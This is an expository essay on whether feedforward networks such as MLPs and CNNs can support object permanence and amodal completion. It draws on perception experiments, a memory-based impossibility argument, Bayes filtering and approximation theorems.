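# Whether multi-layer perceptrons and convolutional networks can support object permanence and amodal completion

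## Hidden objects in human vision, and what a feedforward network is

Object permanence and amodal completion are two abilities of human vision that concern things out of view. Suppose a ball rolls along a table, passes behind a box, and comes out on the far side. Psychologists call the object in front, here the box, the occluder. While the box hides half the ball, people see a ball that continues behind the box, not a half-disc stuck to its side. This is amodal completion, which means representing the hidden part of a partly covered object as present even though nothing of it reaches the eye. When the box hides the whole ball, people still take the ball to exist and have a fair idea of where it is, which is called object permanence.

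The scene comes from Peters and Kriegeskorte's *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021). They call a representation of an object "untethered" when it is free from immediate control by the current sensory input, and they argue that two long-established families of artificial neural network, multi-layer perceptrons and convolutional networks, lack the mechanisms for such representations. Judging that argument requires knowing something about how human vision handles hidden objects and how these networks work.

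### Partly covered shapes

"Amodal" means roughly "not in any sense modality". *Amodal Completion Revisited* (Gerbino, 2020) traces the idea to a 1951 talk in Stockholm by the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte and a colleague. They pointed out that people experience some parts of the world as real even though those parts have no visible colour. Their examples included the back of a solid body and a moving object passing behind a screen, so the original idea covered fully hidden objects too. Most later experiments on completion use still pictures with part of the object showing, which better suit a narrower meaning limited to partly hidden objects.

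A drawing by the Italian psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa shows the difference between modal and amodal completion. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* (Thielen, Bosch and colleagues, 2019) describes it as three black discs, each with a wedge cut out, and three black angles that look like arrowheads. Viewers report a bright triangle pointing upwards, in front of everything else. They see its edges even where the surface on both sides is physically identical, and seeing these illusory edges is modal completion. Viewers also take the discs to be whole, and take there to be a second triangle, in outline and pointing down, behind the bright one. Amodal completion is perceiving the missing wedges and stretches of outline as present without seeing them, as with the far half of the ball.

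People's descriptions of such pictures are weak evidence, since someone may simply reason that a disc is probably whole. Sekuler and Palmer (1992), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects*, therefore measured reaction times, using the fact that people respond faster to a picture that resembles one they saw earlier (the prime). In this kind of experiment, an observer sees the prime and then decides whether two test shapes are the same as each other. After a full circle, people are quicker to say "same" to two full circles than to two notched ones. After a notched circle, which researchers call a "mosaic" shape, they are quicker with the two notched ones. A circle partly behind a square primed like the full circle when it was shown for more than 200 milliseconds. Sekuler and Palmer concluded that the complete interpretation develops over time, possibly after a stage at which vision registers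 only the visible fragments.

Guttman, Sekuler and Kellman (2003), in *Temporal Variations in Visual Completion*, asked whether the delay depends on how much is missing. Their measure takes the reaction time to notched pairs minus the reaction time to complete pairs after a given prime, and subtracts the same difference when there was no prime:

priming = (RT_notched − RT_complete, after the prime) − (RT_notched − RT_complete, without a prime)

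A positive value means that the prime acted like a whole shape. With 20% of the outline covered, circles and squares met the criterion for completion at every delay, from 75 milliseconds up. With 32.5% covered, they met it only at delays of 450 milliseconds or more. Priming values calculated from the published reaction times for circles show this shift. At 255 milliseconds, they are about +70 for the full circle, +13 for the covered one and −113 for the notched one. At 450 milliseconds, they are +59, +52 and −72, so the covered circle's value is close to the full circle's.

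That criterion relies partly on a null result, though. Guttman and colleagues counted a shape as complete when its priming differed significantly from that of the notched shape but not from that of the full shape, with twelve observers in each condition. For the lightly covered circles at 75 milliseconds, the average was +2, between the other two shapes' averages of +21 and −40, which looks more like a halfway stage than a finished completion (the covered squares nearly matched their full versions). The finding that completion slows with heavier occlusion is sturdier. Completion time also varies with the display. Thielen and colleagues give 200 to 400 milliseconds for flat pictures, and under 100 when the two eyes receive slightly different images and the occluder stands out in depth.

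Completion needs some source of information about the missing part. Peters and Kriegeskorte list the general tendency of edges to continue smoothly, knowledge of a particular shape such as a letter, and a view of the object from a moment before. Cues can conflict, as when the simplest continuation of a contour differs from the one suggested by the symmetry of the whole figure. *Perceptual organization and visual awareness* tested a figure of this sort and found that a visible, partly covered prime speeded responses to both completions about equally. Explicit knowledge of the hidden part does not always change what people see. Gerbino describes a demonstration of Michotte's in which viewers lay a pencil across the middle of a triangle, covering gaps or odd kinks in its sides. Although they have just seen the irregular part and covered it themselves, they still see a regular triangle under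 the pencil.

### Fully hidden objects

Michotte's moving example is now called the "tunnel effect". An object goes behind a screen, and after a suitable interval an object comes out on the other side, on the path the first would have followed. People see a single object pass behind the screen, even when what comes out has a different colour or shape. In *A temporal same-object advantage in the tunnel effect*, observers watched several objects swing back and forth behind occluders and had to report occasional colour changes. They did better when the movement gave the impression of one lasting object than when gaps in time or space broke that impression. Monkeys behave in a similar way. In *Dynamic Object Individuation in Rhesus Macaques*, a lemon rolled behind a screen, and a kiwifruit came out at about the moment the lemon should have, then went behind a second screen. The monkeys looked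 for food only behind the second screen, as if the lemon had turned into the kiwifruit.

If an object can change its appearance and remain the same object, its representation must be separable from the list of its features. Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs built a theory on this in 1992. Their object-reviewing task begins with two shapes, each with a letter inside. The letters vanish, the shapes move, sometimes changing places, and then one letter appears in one of them for the observer to name. People name it faster when it appears in the shape that held it before, even though that shape is now somewhere else. The researchers explained this with the object file, a temporary record that follows one object, collects its properties and persists when those properties change. Peters and Kriegeskorte quote the theory's best-known illustration, in which onlookers cry "It's a bird;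 it's a plane; it's Superman!" and mean the same object throughout. The nearest counterpart in artificial networks is the "slot", a set of units that engineers later introduced to represent one object. In a related theory, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed an index that points to an object but holds none of its properties.

People can maintain only a few such records or pointers at once. In the standard test, observers see a set of identical items, some of which flash to mark them as targets. All the items then move around, and at the end the observer says whether a given item was a target. Scholl and Pylyshyn (1999), in *Tracking Multiple Items Through Occlusion*, had people track four items out of eight while the items kept disappearing behind bars on the screen. The bars did not impair performance, but it dropped when the items vanished for the same length of time by shrinking to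 a point and growing back, or by blinking out instantly. People therefore coped with the kind of disappearance an occluder produces, in which an edge gradually covers the object from one side, rather than with gaps in general.

People can usually track three or four objects, even through full occlusion, but the number depends on speed. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, found that people could follow up to eight objects at slow speeds and only one at very fast speeds, and concluded that the limit is set by a flexible resource rather than a fixed number of places.

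It is less clear what the record contains while the object is hidden. Peters and Kriegeskorte report that when tracked objects suddenly disappear, people can say where they were and how they were moving but have trouble consciously recalling their shape and colour. *Human vision maintains a rich representation of objects moving behind an occluder* (Sertakan, Burr and Cicchini, 2026) suggests that colour is nonetheless retained. Thirteen observers watched two coloured disks move along an arc and pass behind a black occluder for two seconds. Halfway through, a third disk flashed between the places where the hidden disks should have been, and the observers judged whether it was greener or pinker than a remembered standard. The hidden disks pulled the judgement towards their own colour, with a weight of 36%. The weight was 3% when the disks stopped short of the occluder and 7% when the flash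 fell off their path, neither distinguishable from zero. In 76% of trials the observers answered before the disks reappeared, so the reappearance can't explain the effect. The measure is indirect and the sample is small, but the two controls make it hard to attribute the effect to a general memory of the colours.

### What infants expect

The term object permanence comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that infants lack it until about nine months. Before that age, they do not lift a cloth to get a toy they have just seen someone cover. But getting the toy this way takes two coordinated actions, and a baby could fail at that and still represent the toy. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) describes a test that required no reaching. Infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until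 they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where the two would have touched. In the other, a trick made the screen appear to swing through the box. The infants looked longer at the impossible event.

*Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) repeated this with younger children. At four and a half months, they looked at the impossible event for an average of 29.2 seconds and at the possible one for 17.7. A control group that saw the same two screen movements with no box behind the screen looked for 15.1 and 16.2 seconds, so the larger swing was not more interesting in itself. At three and a half months, the group as a whole showed no difference. Baillargeon then split these infants by how quickly they had lost interest in the swinging screen, and those who lost interest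 quickly did look longer at the impossible event (23.8 seconds against 14.7). This split is suspect because it was made after looking at the data, but a second group of 24 infants showed the same pattern.

Researchers disagree about what infants' looking times show. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, varied which event the infants saw first and concluded that looking times reflected a preference for novel or familiar events. Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2015) take a middle position. They argue that young infants can perceive that a hidden object persists, but only when several visual cues to it coincide, and that this ability grows over the first six months. Perception of partly hidden objects also depends on cues. According to *Perception of partly occluded objects in infancy* (1983), four-month-olds treat a rod with a covered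 middle as one object when its two ends move together. The ages at which these abilities begin are therefore uncertain, but adults have both.

### Feedforward and recurrent networks

An object file describes something human vision achieves but doesn't specify the circuitry that achieves it, as Peters and Kriegeskorte say of cognitive theories in general. In artificial neural networks, by contrast, every step is explicit arithmetic.

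A network consists of units, each of which holds a number. In a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) the units form layers, and every unit in a layer receives the numbers of all units in the layer before:

h = s(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of incoming numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. W is a table of weights, one for each connection, and b is a list of constants, one for each unit. The function s is nonlinear; a common choice replaces every negative number with zero. The result h becomes the x of the next layer, and the last layer gives the output. Without s, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because two weighted sums in a row amount to one weighted sum.

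A convolutional network (CNN) uses the same arithmetic with far fewer weights. Each unit receives only a small patch of the layer below, and all positions share one set of weights, the filter:

h(p) = s(Σ_d w(d) · x(p + d) + b)

Here p is a position in the image, and d runs over the patch around it, say three pixels by three. A filter w that responds to a vertical edge does so wherever the edge lies in the image. Using the same filter at every position also reduces the number of weights. For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, a fully connected layer of 1,000 units has ten million weights, while a three-by-three filter has nine. In practice, a convolutional layer applies many filters.

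A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. In the first layer of this example, it is three pixels wide. A second-layer unit combines a three-by-three block of first-layer units, so its receptive field is five pixels wide, and by the tenth layer the width is 21. Most CNNs also shrink the image between layers, which makes receptive fields grow much faster. In the scene with the ball and the box, an early unit over the middle of the box receives only pixels of the box, while a late one may receive the box, the visible part of the ball and much of the table.

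The weights come from training by example. A program starts with random weights, feeds in an image, and compares the output with the answer that the engineers want, such as the label "ball". A single number, the loss L, expresses how wrong the output was. The program then works out how L would change with each weight w and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

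where η is the size of the step. It repeats this over a great many examples. The wanted answer need not be a label: it can equally be the full outline of a half-covered object, and what a network learns depends heavily on that choice. After training the weights normally stay as they are.

MLPs and CNNs are both feedforward networks. Signals pass once from input to output, and nothing remains for the next input. A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself:

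h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t)

At step t, a recurrent network combines the current input x_t, for example one frame of a video, with its state h_(t−1), the activity left over from the previous step. In the simplest version, F is the MLP layer with one more term, h_t = s(Wx_t + Uh_(t−1) + b), where U holds the weights of the loop. If U is zero, this reduces to the feedforward layer. The input may also be a still image, presented again at each step while the state keeps changing. State and weights are easy to confuse because people call both memory. The weights hold what the network learned in training about balls in general, whereas the state can differ according to whether a particular ball rolled past a second ago.

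Feedforward and recurrent networks are both decades old. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024) cites work from 1958 and 1989 for feedforward networks and from 1990 and 1997 for recurrent ones. Calling an MLP or a CNN "classic" describes its wiring, though, so a large, recently trained CNN can qualify. A classic network has no loops, stored state or attention. With attention, the network computes from the current input how strongly each part of the image should influence each other part, whereas in a classic MLP or CNN the trained weights fix those strengths in advance.

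## Why a network without memory cannot keep track of a fully hidden object

Peters and Kriegeskorte make two criticisms of feedforward CNNs. The first is that these networks analyse each frame separately, so nothing they compute about the present can depend on the past. This amounts to saying that some tasks are impossible for them, and there is a short proof for the case of a fully hidden object. The second criticism is only a doubt, that the networks "may also not be ideal for parsing scenes into objects", but it is the one that matters for partly covered shapes.

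### The argument in its own terms

A network's representation of the ball is tethered if it disappears along with the ball's pixels. *What is a perceptual object?* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2019), a conference abstract that preceded the review, describes recognition networks as "largely tethered to the sensory input".

The review also uses "tethered" more narrowly, for representations tied to positions on the retina, which therefore shift whenever the eyes move. As the ball rolls behind the box, its representation becomes untethered in stages. While half the ball still shows, the visual system groups the visible pieces and completes the shape, and the result remains tied to the retina. Only some objects then receive an object file, which can persist after the object has disappeared completely. By this account, completion happens while the representation is still partly tethered, whereas permanence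 requires an untethered one, which is a good reason to judge the two abilities separately.

Peters and Kriegeskorte also write that CNNs "represent things as stuff". Stuff means the parts of a scene that vision registers through summary statistics, such as the average texture of a gravel path. Things are the objects it picks out individually, each with its own parts and features. A CNN pools its filter outputs over larger and larger regions, which works surprisingly well for naming the main object in a photograph but leaves no explicit record of which edge or patch of colour belongs to which object. In support, they cite findings that CNNs rely more on texture than people do. That evidence is weaker than it may look, because training on different images can change how much a network relies on texture without any change to its wiring.

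The review then lists mechanisms found in older and smaller models but not in classic MLPs and CNNs. Some of those models had sideways connections through which neighbouring feature detectors filled in each other's gaps. Others could open or close the path between two units (gating), reserve units for a single object, or hold activity after the input had gone. Models with feedback connections compared a hypothesis about the whole object with the image. A network without these mechanisms may still reach the same result by another route. Peters and Kriegeskorte accept that a feedforward network can memorise frequently needed inferences and generalise from them to some extent. They object that this is inefficient, because fixed filters would have to cover every shape, size and position of an object, and every way in which one object can overlap another.

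### What it means for a network to "support" permanence

The claim that a network supports object permanence could mean that some setting of its weights gives the right answers, that ordinary training arrives at such a setting, or that the network gets its answers the way people do, with the same limits and errors. The first can easily be true without the other two. People track targets less well when the targets blink out than when they slip behind bars, so a network that tracked both equally well would have the ability without resembling human vision. A network trained only to name photographs might show no sign of an ability that other training would have given it.

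The review's criticism about time concerns what these networks can compute, while its point about texture concerns what they learn in training. The proof below is also about what they can compute, which makes it a strong result, because if no weights give the right answer, no training procedure can find them.

### Two screens and one picture

Two identical screens stand on a table. A ball rolls behind one of them and stops, on the left in half the trials and on the right in the other half. A second later, a camera takes a frame, x. The ball is out of sight and the screens look alike, so x is the same picture, pixel for pixel, in both cases. A feedforward network with fixed weights computes a function f of x, and its answer can't vary with anything that x leaves out. Its chance of being correct is therefore

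P(correct) = ½ · P(f(x) = left) + ½ · P(f(x) = right) = ½

because the two probabilities on the right add up to one. This holds whether the network always gives the same answer or has a random component. The number of layers, units and training examples doesn't enter into it. A well-known theorem says that a wide enough MLP can approximate any continuous function of its input, but that is no help here, because the correct answer is not a function of this input.

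With k screens, the same reasoning limits accuracy to 1/k. If the ball goes left on 70% of trials, a network that always answers "left" is right 70% of the time without tracking anything, so a fair test needs balanced trials. The network also cannot tell whether there is a ball at all. If a ball rolls behind a screen on half the trials and there is no ball on the rest, the later frames are again identical.

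Training such a network to give the ball's position, with squared error as the loss, would push its answer towards the average of the two positions, a point midway between the screens, where the ball never is. A network trained to give probabilities would do better and settle on 50% for each screen, the best possible estimate without information from earlier frames.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proved a stronger version for systems that act repeatedly. Their example has two conditions that look the same. In one condition, action A earns a reward and switches the world to the other condition, while action B incurs a penalty of the same size and changes nothing. In the other condition, A and B swap roles. A system that always picks A earns at most one reward and then incurs the penalty at every step,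 and one that picks at random breaks even on average. A system that alternates A and B incurs at most one penalty and then earns the reward at every step, but it needs memory to alternate. Choosing at random therefore reduces the loss from lacking memory but does not remove it, and the remaining gap can be arbitrarily large if the reward is large enough.

The amount of memory needed can be very small. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) describes recurrent networks in a maze where a cue at the start determines which way to turn at the end of a corridor of identical cells. With k possible cues, every network that solved the task carried at least log₂ k bits of information about the cue along the corridor. With two possible cues, the networks carried a measured 1.00 to 1.50 bits, which fell to zero after the turn. A feedforward network that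 receives one frame at a time carries no information from one frame to the next, whatever its size.

Robot experiments fit this arithmetic. *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which an operator pushed three identical cups forward in random order so that one of them covered a red block, and the robot had to lift that cup. When its network received only the current frame, the robot succeeded in 6 of 20 trials, close to the one in three expected from picking a cup at random. In all 14 failures, the robot chose the wrong cup rather than fumbling the grasp.

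In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) tested a robot-control model without memory on a set of simulated tasks. In seven of them, the robot had to choose among several candidates after the cue that identified the right one had disappeared. It succeeded in 33 of 140 trials. Choosing at random and then handling the objects flawlessly would give 35.3 successes on average. Since real handling isn't flawless, the robot could have chosen slightly better than chance without the results showing it, but there is no sign that it chose much better. The robot had clearly learned to handle the objects, since random movements succeeded only once in 4,500 episodes across the whole set of tasks.

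Both robot studies use large modern networks with attention rather than classic MLPs or CNNs. The proof depends on what input the network receives, not on its architecture, so it still applies.

### Traces in the frame

The proof requires the two frames to be identical, but in real scenes they often differ. A hidden ball may cast a shadow past the edge of the screen, or make a bulge in a cloth that covers it. In principle, a difference of a few pixels is enough for a feedforward network to answer correctly every time, though it may not learn to use that difference in training. Success on a hidden-object test is therefore weak evidence of memory unless the experimenters have ruled out such traces.

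The position of a robot's own arm can also reveal an earlier choice. In another condition, Zhang and colleagues had the operator drive the arm towards a wrong cup and let go. With only the current frame as input, the robot lifted the cup beside the arm in all 20 trials, far worse than choosing at random. This is probably because the position of a reaching arm nearly always gave away the target in the training demonstrations. Once a reach has begun, a network without memory can infer the choice from where the arm is in the frame. Cherepanov and colleagues also warn that hiding a cue for a while doesn't guarantee that a policy without memory will fail.

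A partly hidden object leaves the largest trace in the frame. A frame with half a ball visible at the left screen differs from one with half a ball visible at the right, so the proof does not apply to amodal completion.

### Time windows

A feedforward network need not receive only one frame. Engineers can stack the last n frames into a single input, or use a three-dimensional convolution, in which the filter extends over time as well as space:

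h(p, t) = s(Σ_d Σ_τ w(d, τ) · x(p + d, t − τ) + b)

Here τ counts frames back from the present, for example from 0 to 2. Stacking layers lets the network cover more frames, just as it widens the receptive field in space, so ten layers of three-frame filters cover 21 frames. The network still has no loops, but if the ball disappears within those frames, the two cases give different inputs. The proof then no longer applies, and a feedforward network can in principle give the right answer.

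A network that receives a stack of recent frames still cannot tell where the ball is once it has been out of sight for the whole window, because every frame in the stack then shows the same two screens. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, trained one version of a video model on clips of 16 frames at 7.5 frames per second, a window of about 2.1 seconds. Cherepanov and colleagues list robot models that receive one, two, six or 16 frames, and in 28 of their tasks the cue stays hidden for more than 16 steps, which at ten steps per second is 1.6 seconds. Xie and Alanwar also found that a model could lose a moving object within 0.3 seconds of its disappearance, even though earlier frames showing the object were still in the input.

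Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the moment an object is covered falls outside a network's window of recent frames. One version of their robot received the first frame of the episode, which did not yet show the block, and seven recent frames taken one second apart. When it could act at once, it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials and chose a wrong cup only once. After a ten-second pause, the window no longer included the covering of the block, and the robot succeeded in 8 of 20 trials and chose a wrong cup in the other 12. A version that received every past frame and one with a stored state of fixed size both chose the correct cup in all 20 trials after the pause. None of the versions had met such pauses in training, so unfamiliarity alone probably does not explain the drop.

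A longer window is the obvious remedy, but it needs more computation with every added frame. The version with all past frames chose correctly after the pause but failed in six trials because its gripper closed too early or too late, which the researchers attributed to long waits between commands. In a separate timing test, its median computing time per request rose from 1.3 seconds with up to ten past frames to 6.5 seconds with more than thirty, while the version with a stored state stayed at about 1.1 seconds. In the robot shell game in *MemoryWAM* (2026), a model that kept the full history was so slow that it missed the swapping of the cups. Taking frames less often lets a window cover more time with the same computation, but a ball that crosses a gap in half a second may then not appear in any frame.

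A buffer of recent frames is a memory, but it sits outside the network and discards the oldest frame on a fixed schedule, regardless of what that frame contains.

### Memory outside the network, and loops

Classical tracking systems also keep their memory outside the network. A CNN detects the ball in each frame, and a separate program, often a Kalman filter, estimates the ball's position and speed and the uncertainty in both. When the CNN detects nothing, the filter moves its estimate along at the last known speed. The whole system therefore represents the hidden ball, for a long time if necessary. But the CNN's output is still the same for both screens, so this success doesn't count against Peters and Kriegeskorte. Such designs also take a lot of manual work. Ondrúška and Posner (2016) point out in *Deep Tracking* that engineers have to specify how objects move and how the sensor behaves,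 and that the system needs a reliable way to match detections to objects.

Another possibility is to feed the network's last output back in along with the new frame, so that y_t = f(x_t, y_(t−1)). The output then serves as a stored state, so the system is recurrent even if f is an ordinary CNN. (Copying the layers once for each time step turns a recurrent network back into a feedforward one, but only for a fixed number of steps.)

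For the two screens, very little recurrence is enough. Suppose that one unit, c, becomes positive when the frame shows a ball half covered by the left screen, and is otherwise zero. A second unit, m, adds this signal to its own previous value:

m_t = max(0, m_(t−1) + c_t)

Once c has been positive, m stays positive however long the ball is out of sight. A matching pair of units does the same for the right screen, and the larger of the two totals gives the answer. This memory is crude because m stays positive even after the ball has come out again, and it contains no estimate of how far the ball has moved. Learned gates can control when a unit stores or clears its content. There is also a mathematical answer to the separate question of what that content should be at each moment.

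### The Bayes filter

The Bayes filter is the ideal that a stored state approximates. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state of the hidden world given everything observed so far. In the simplest case, a state s is the ball's position. Each new frame x_t brings two steps:

predict: b⁻_t(s) = Σ_s′ P(s | s′) · b_(t−1)(s′)

correct: b_t(s) = P(x_t | s) · b⁻_t(s) / Z

The prediction moves the old belief forward one step using P(s | s′), the probability that the ball goes from state s′ to state s in that step. The correction then multiplies each state's probability by how likely the new frame is in that state, and Z rescales the results so they add up to one. The filter needs only the previous belief and the new frame, just as a recurrent network needs only its previous state and the new input.

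For a small example, let a ball roll to the right along a row of cells. At each step it moves one cell with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2. A screen covers cells 3, 4 and 5, and the ball was last seen in cell 2. At step 1 it is gone from cell 2, so it must be in cell 3. The belief then develops as follows, with the ball still out of sight at every step:

| Step | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 (in view) |
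|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 4% | 32% | 64% | 0% |
| 4, predicted | 0.8% | 9.6% | 38.4% | 51.2% |
| 4, corrected | 1.6% | 19.7% | 78.7% | 0% |

At steps 2 and 3 the frame rules nothing out, so the belief changes only through prediction. At step 4, the predicted probability that the ball has come out into cell 6 is 51.2%. The frame shows that cell empty, so its probability falls to zero, and dividing the others by the remaining 0.488 makes them sum to one again. The ball's absence from cell 6 is evidence that the ball is slow. If the camera missed a visible ball one time in ten, cell 6 would keep a probability of 9.5%. The frames at steps 1 to 4 are identical, so a network that receives only the current frame would have to give the same answer for all four, even though the correct belief is different at each step.

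Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, recall a standard result: the belief is a sufficient statistic of the history, so a system with the correct belief could not act any better by consulting the old frames. This is why a state of fixed size can in principle replace a window that keeps growing. But the belief itself can be enormous. A dozen identical objects on a grid of 50 by 50 cells have more than 10³⁰ possible arrangements, and the state must also include their speeds, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Outside toy problems, a network can only approximate this belief.

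Ondrúška and Posner trained a network to do this on a grid of that size. Up to 12 discs moved around a simulated robot whose laser scanner registered only the nearest surfaces. The network was very small, with four convolutional layers and about 11,000 weights. It differed from a classic CNN only in that its third layer kept its activity from one time step to the next and combined it with the new input. During training, they blanked out the input for several steps and compared the network's predictions with what the scanner would have registered. Without the blanking, they argue, the network would have learned only to copy the visible parts of the scene. The trained network followed discs through long periods of complete occlusion, though it could not place a disc that had never been in view. The evidence is mostly example frames and a video, all from simulation, but it shows that adding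 a loop to otherwise ordinary layers can help a great deal.

It is harder to establish whether a trained recurrent network computes something like a belief. Lambrechts and colleagues trained several kinds of recurrent network on mazes and navigation tasks for which they could calculate or approximate the belief separately. As the networks learned, their states shared more information with the belief about task-relevant variables and less with the belief about irrelevant ones. Networks whose states shared more information with the belief also earned higher rewards. These results are correlations, and the environments were simple. Peters and Kriegeskorte wrote in 2021 that getting recurrent networks to perform this kind of inference on natural video was still a challenge.

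## Completing a partly hidden object from one image: what it takes, and networks trained to do it

The proof about the two screens doesn't apply to a ball half covered by a box, because all the evidence for completing the ball is in one picture. People complete such pictures on first sight, using the kind of lasting knowledge a network can store in its weights. The task is therefore to map an image to a completed shape, which is the kind of function a feedforward network computes.

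A full circle and a notched circle look the same when a square covers the notch, which limits how often any person or network can identify the hidden shape correctly. Recurrent networks have the same limit, because processing the same picture for longer adds no information. A "correct" completion can therefore mean either the shape actually behind the square or the shape people perceive there. Michotte's triangle under the pencil shows that the two can differ.

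### What the approximation theorem guarantees

The theorem about wide MLPs, which was no help with the two screens, does apply here. In its simplest form it concerns a network with one hidden layer of H units:

G(x) = Σ_j a_j · s(w_j · x + b_j), with j running from 1 to H

Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, such as all images with brightness values between 0 and 1. For every tolerance ε > 0, there is a number of units H and a set of weights for which |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the set. As Berzal (2026) explains in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, George Cybenko and Ken-ichi Funahashi independently proved this for S-shaped functions s. A later theorem covers every continuous s that is not a polynomial, including the common one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Universal Approximation Theorem for Equivariant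 Maps by Group CNNs* (2020) gives a version for functions with many outputs, such as mappings from one image to another.

A CNN that doesn't shrink the image can compute only functions whose output shifts along with the input, apart from effects at the image border. Completion is such a function, because if the ball and the box both move left, so does the completed ball. *On the Universal Approximation Property of Deep Fully Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lin, Shen and Li, 2022) proves that deep CNNs can approximate functions of this kind as closely as desired. Two channels per layer and filters two pixels wide suffice if the network is deep enough.

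The theorem requires f to be continuous, but completion can change abruptly, for example from one bar to two as the visible pieces move out of alignment. This is a minor problem, because a network can approximate the abrupt change with a steep slope and will be wrong only near the switching point.

More importantly, Berzal points out that the theorem gives no indication of how many units a given accuracy requires, whether training will find the right weights, or whether a network trained on a limited set of examples will do well on new ones. The number of units could be enormous. One bound in *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lets the number of weights grow as (1/ε)^(d/n), where ε is the error, d is the number of inputs, and n measures how smooth the function is. For an image of only 10 by 10 pixels and a smoothness of 2, halving the error multiplies this bound by 2⁵⁰, about a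 million billion. Other functions need far fewer units. Berzal quotes a theorem by Andrew Barron for functions without too much fine-grained variation, where the error with H units is at most C/√H. Quadrupling the number of units therefore halves the bound on the error whatever the size of the image, though the constant C may be large. Depth can also help, since some functions need exponentially more units in a shallow network than in a deep one.

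None of these theorems establishes how large a network completion requires. Peters and Kriegeskorte object on grounds of size, doubting that a feedforward network with a realistic number of units and weights can make such inferences well.

### From visible edges to a hidden surface

To complete the ball behind the box, a network first has to assign the border between them to the box. If it assigns the border to the ball instead, it treats the ball as a half-disc. The usual clue is a T-junction, where the ball's outline meets the edge of the box as the stem of a T meets its crossbar. The edge that forms the crossbar normally belongs to the object in front.

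If the object shows on both sides of the occluder, the next problem is which fragments belong together. Philip Kellman and Thomas Shipley proposed a rule in 1991 that they called relatability. Extend the two visible edges behind the occluder until they meet. If they meet at an angle of 90 degrees or more, they are relatable, and the visual system joins them. If u₁ and u₂ are arrows of length one pointing from the meeting point back towards the two visible edges, the condition is simply

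u₁ · u₂ ≤ 0

The two halves of a straight edge give −1, the covered corner of a square gives 0, and edges that meet at 60 degrees give 0.5 and stay separate. A few feedforward layers could compute this from the positions and directions of the edges.

Tse (1999), in *Complete mergeability and amodal completion*, argues that relatable edges are neither necessary nor sufficient for completion, and that no other single image cue is either, including T-junctions. Tse shows one figure that people complete although it has no relatable edges and another that they don't complete although its edges are relatable. Tse proposes that the visual system first infers solid bodies from the image, then joins two of them if their continuations behind the occluder would merge entirely. A monkey needs some representation of a branch's volume anyway, because it has to reach around the far side to grab it. If Tse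 is right, local edge rules won't be enough for a network either, and it will have to work out something like solid shape in its intermediate layers. That takes more layers, but the argument doesn't require recurrent connections.

The network must also treat the covered region as unknown rather than empty. Suppose a unit representing "full circle" adds a point for each of twelve stretches of outline that is present in the image and subtracts a point for each that is absent. A box covers five of them. If the covered stretches count as absent, the score is 7 − 5 = 2, and the circle looks like a poor explanation of the image. If they count as unknown, the score is 7, and there is no evidence against the circle. Peters and Kriegeskorte describe this as not mistaking absence of evidence for evidence of absence. They connect it with the finding that people complete shapes behind an occluder but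 not shapes with a piece deleted.

The mechanisms they propose for this rely on feedback, among them explaining-away, in which the recognised box accounts for the missing outline. Yet the arithmetic itself is within reach of an ordinary feedforward unit. Let x be 1 if the outline is present at some spot and 0 if not, and let c be 1 if something covers the spot. Then the penalty

max(0, 1 − x − c)

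is 1 only where the outline is absent and nothing covers it. The hard part is finding c, because earlier layers must already have established that the box is in front.

Finally, the box and the hidden half of the ball occupy the same part of the image. A network that labels each pixel with one object cannot represent both, and one that overwrites the box's features with the ball's no longer represents the box. Peters and Kriegeskorte therefore want separate units for inferred features, so that the occluder and the surface behind it can be represented together in different depth planes. A CNN can do this with a separate output map for each object, since both maps can be positive at the same pixel.

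### How many filters, and how far they reach

A feedforward network could, in principle, have a ready-made filter for every possible scene, and Peters and Kriegeskorte's objection is easiest to follow for such a network. With 100 shapes in ten sizes, there are 1,000 forms. If any form can cover any other at 10,000 relative positions, there are ten billion combinations, and real objects come in far more than 100 shapes. Smooth outlines make the problem worse. An outline of 20 short segments, each of which can bend left, bend right or go straight, has about 3.5 billion versions, although only some of them form a closed shape.

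Deep networks don't need a separate unit for each complete scene. A CNN reuses each filter at every position, and its layers can detect edges, then fragments, then how the fragments line up. A network that only has to draw the missing stretch of an outline also doesn't need a separate unit for every outline that stretch might belong to. So the objection, though strong against a single layer of templates, is much weaker against a network that combines parts over many layers. Peters and Kriegeskorte's own proposal also uses fixed filters for common parts, but it combines them by switching connections on and off for each image.

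Distance is a more definite constraint. A stack of L convolutional layers with three-by-three filters has a receptive field 2L + 1 pixels wide. Suppose the box hides 50 pixels of an edge. A unit midway between the two visible ends has to receive something from 25 pixels away on either side:

2L + 1 ≥ 51, so L ≥ 25

Twenty-five layers are just enough to reach the two ends, and measuring their directions takes a few more. A gap of 200 pixels requires at least 100 layers. In an MLP, every unit in the first layer receives the whole image, but the network has to learn separately for each position what a CNN learns once.

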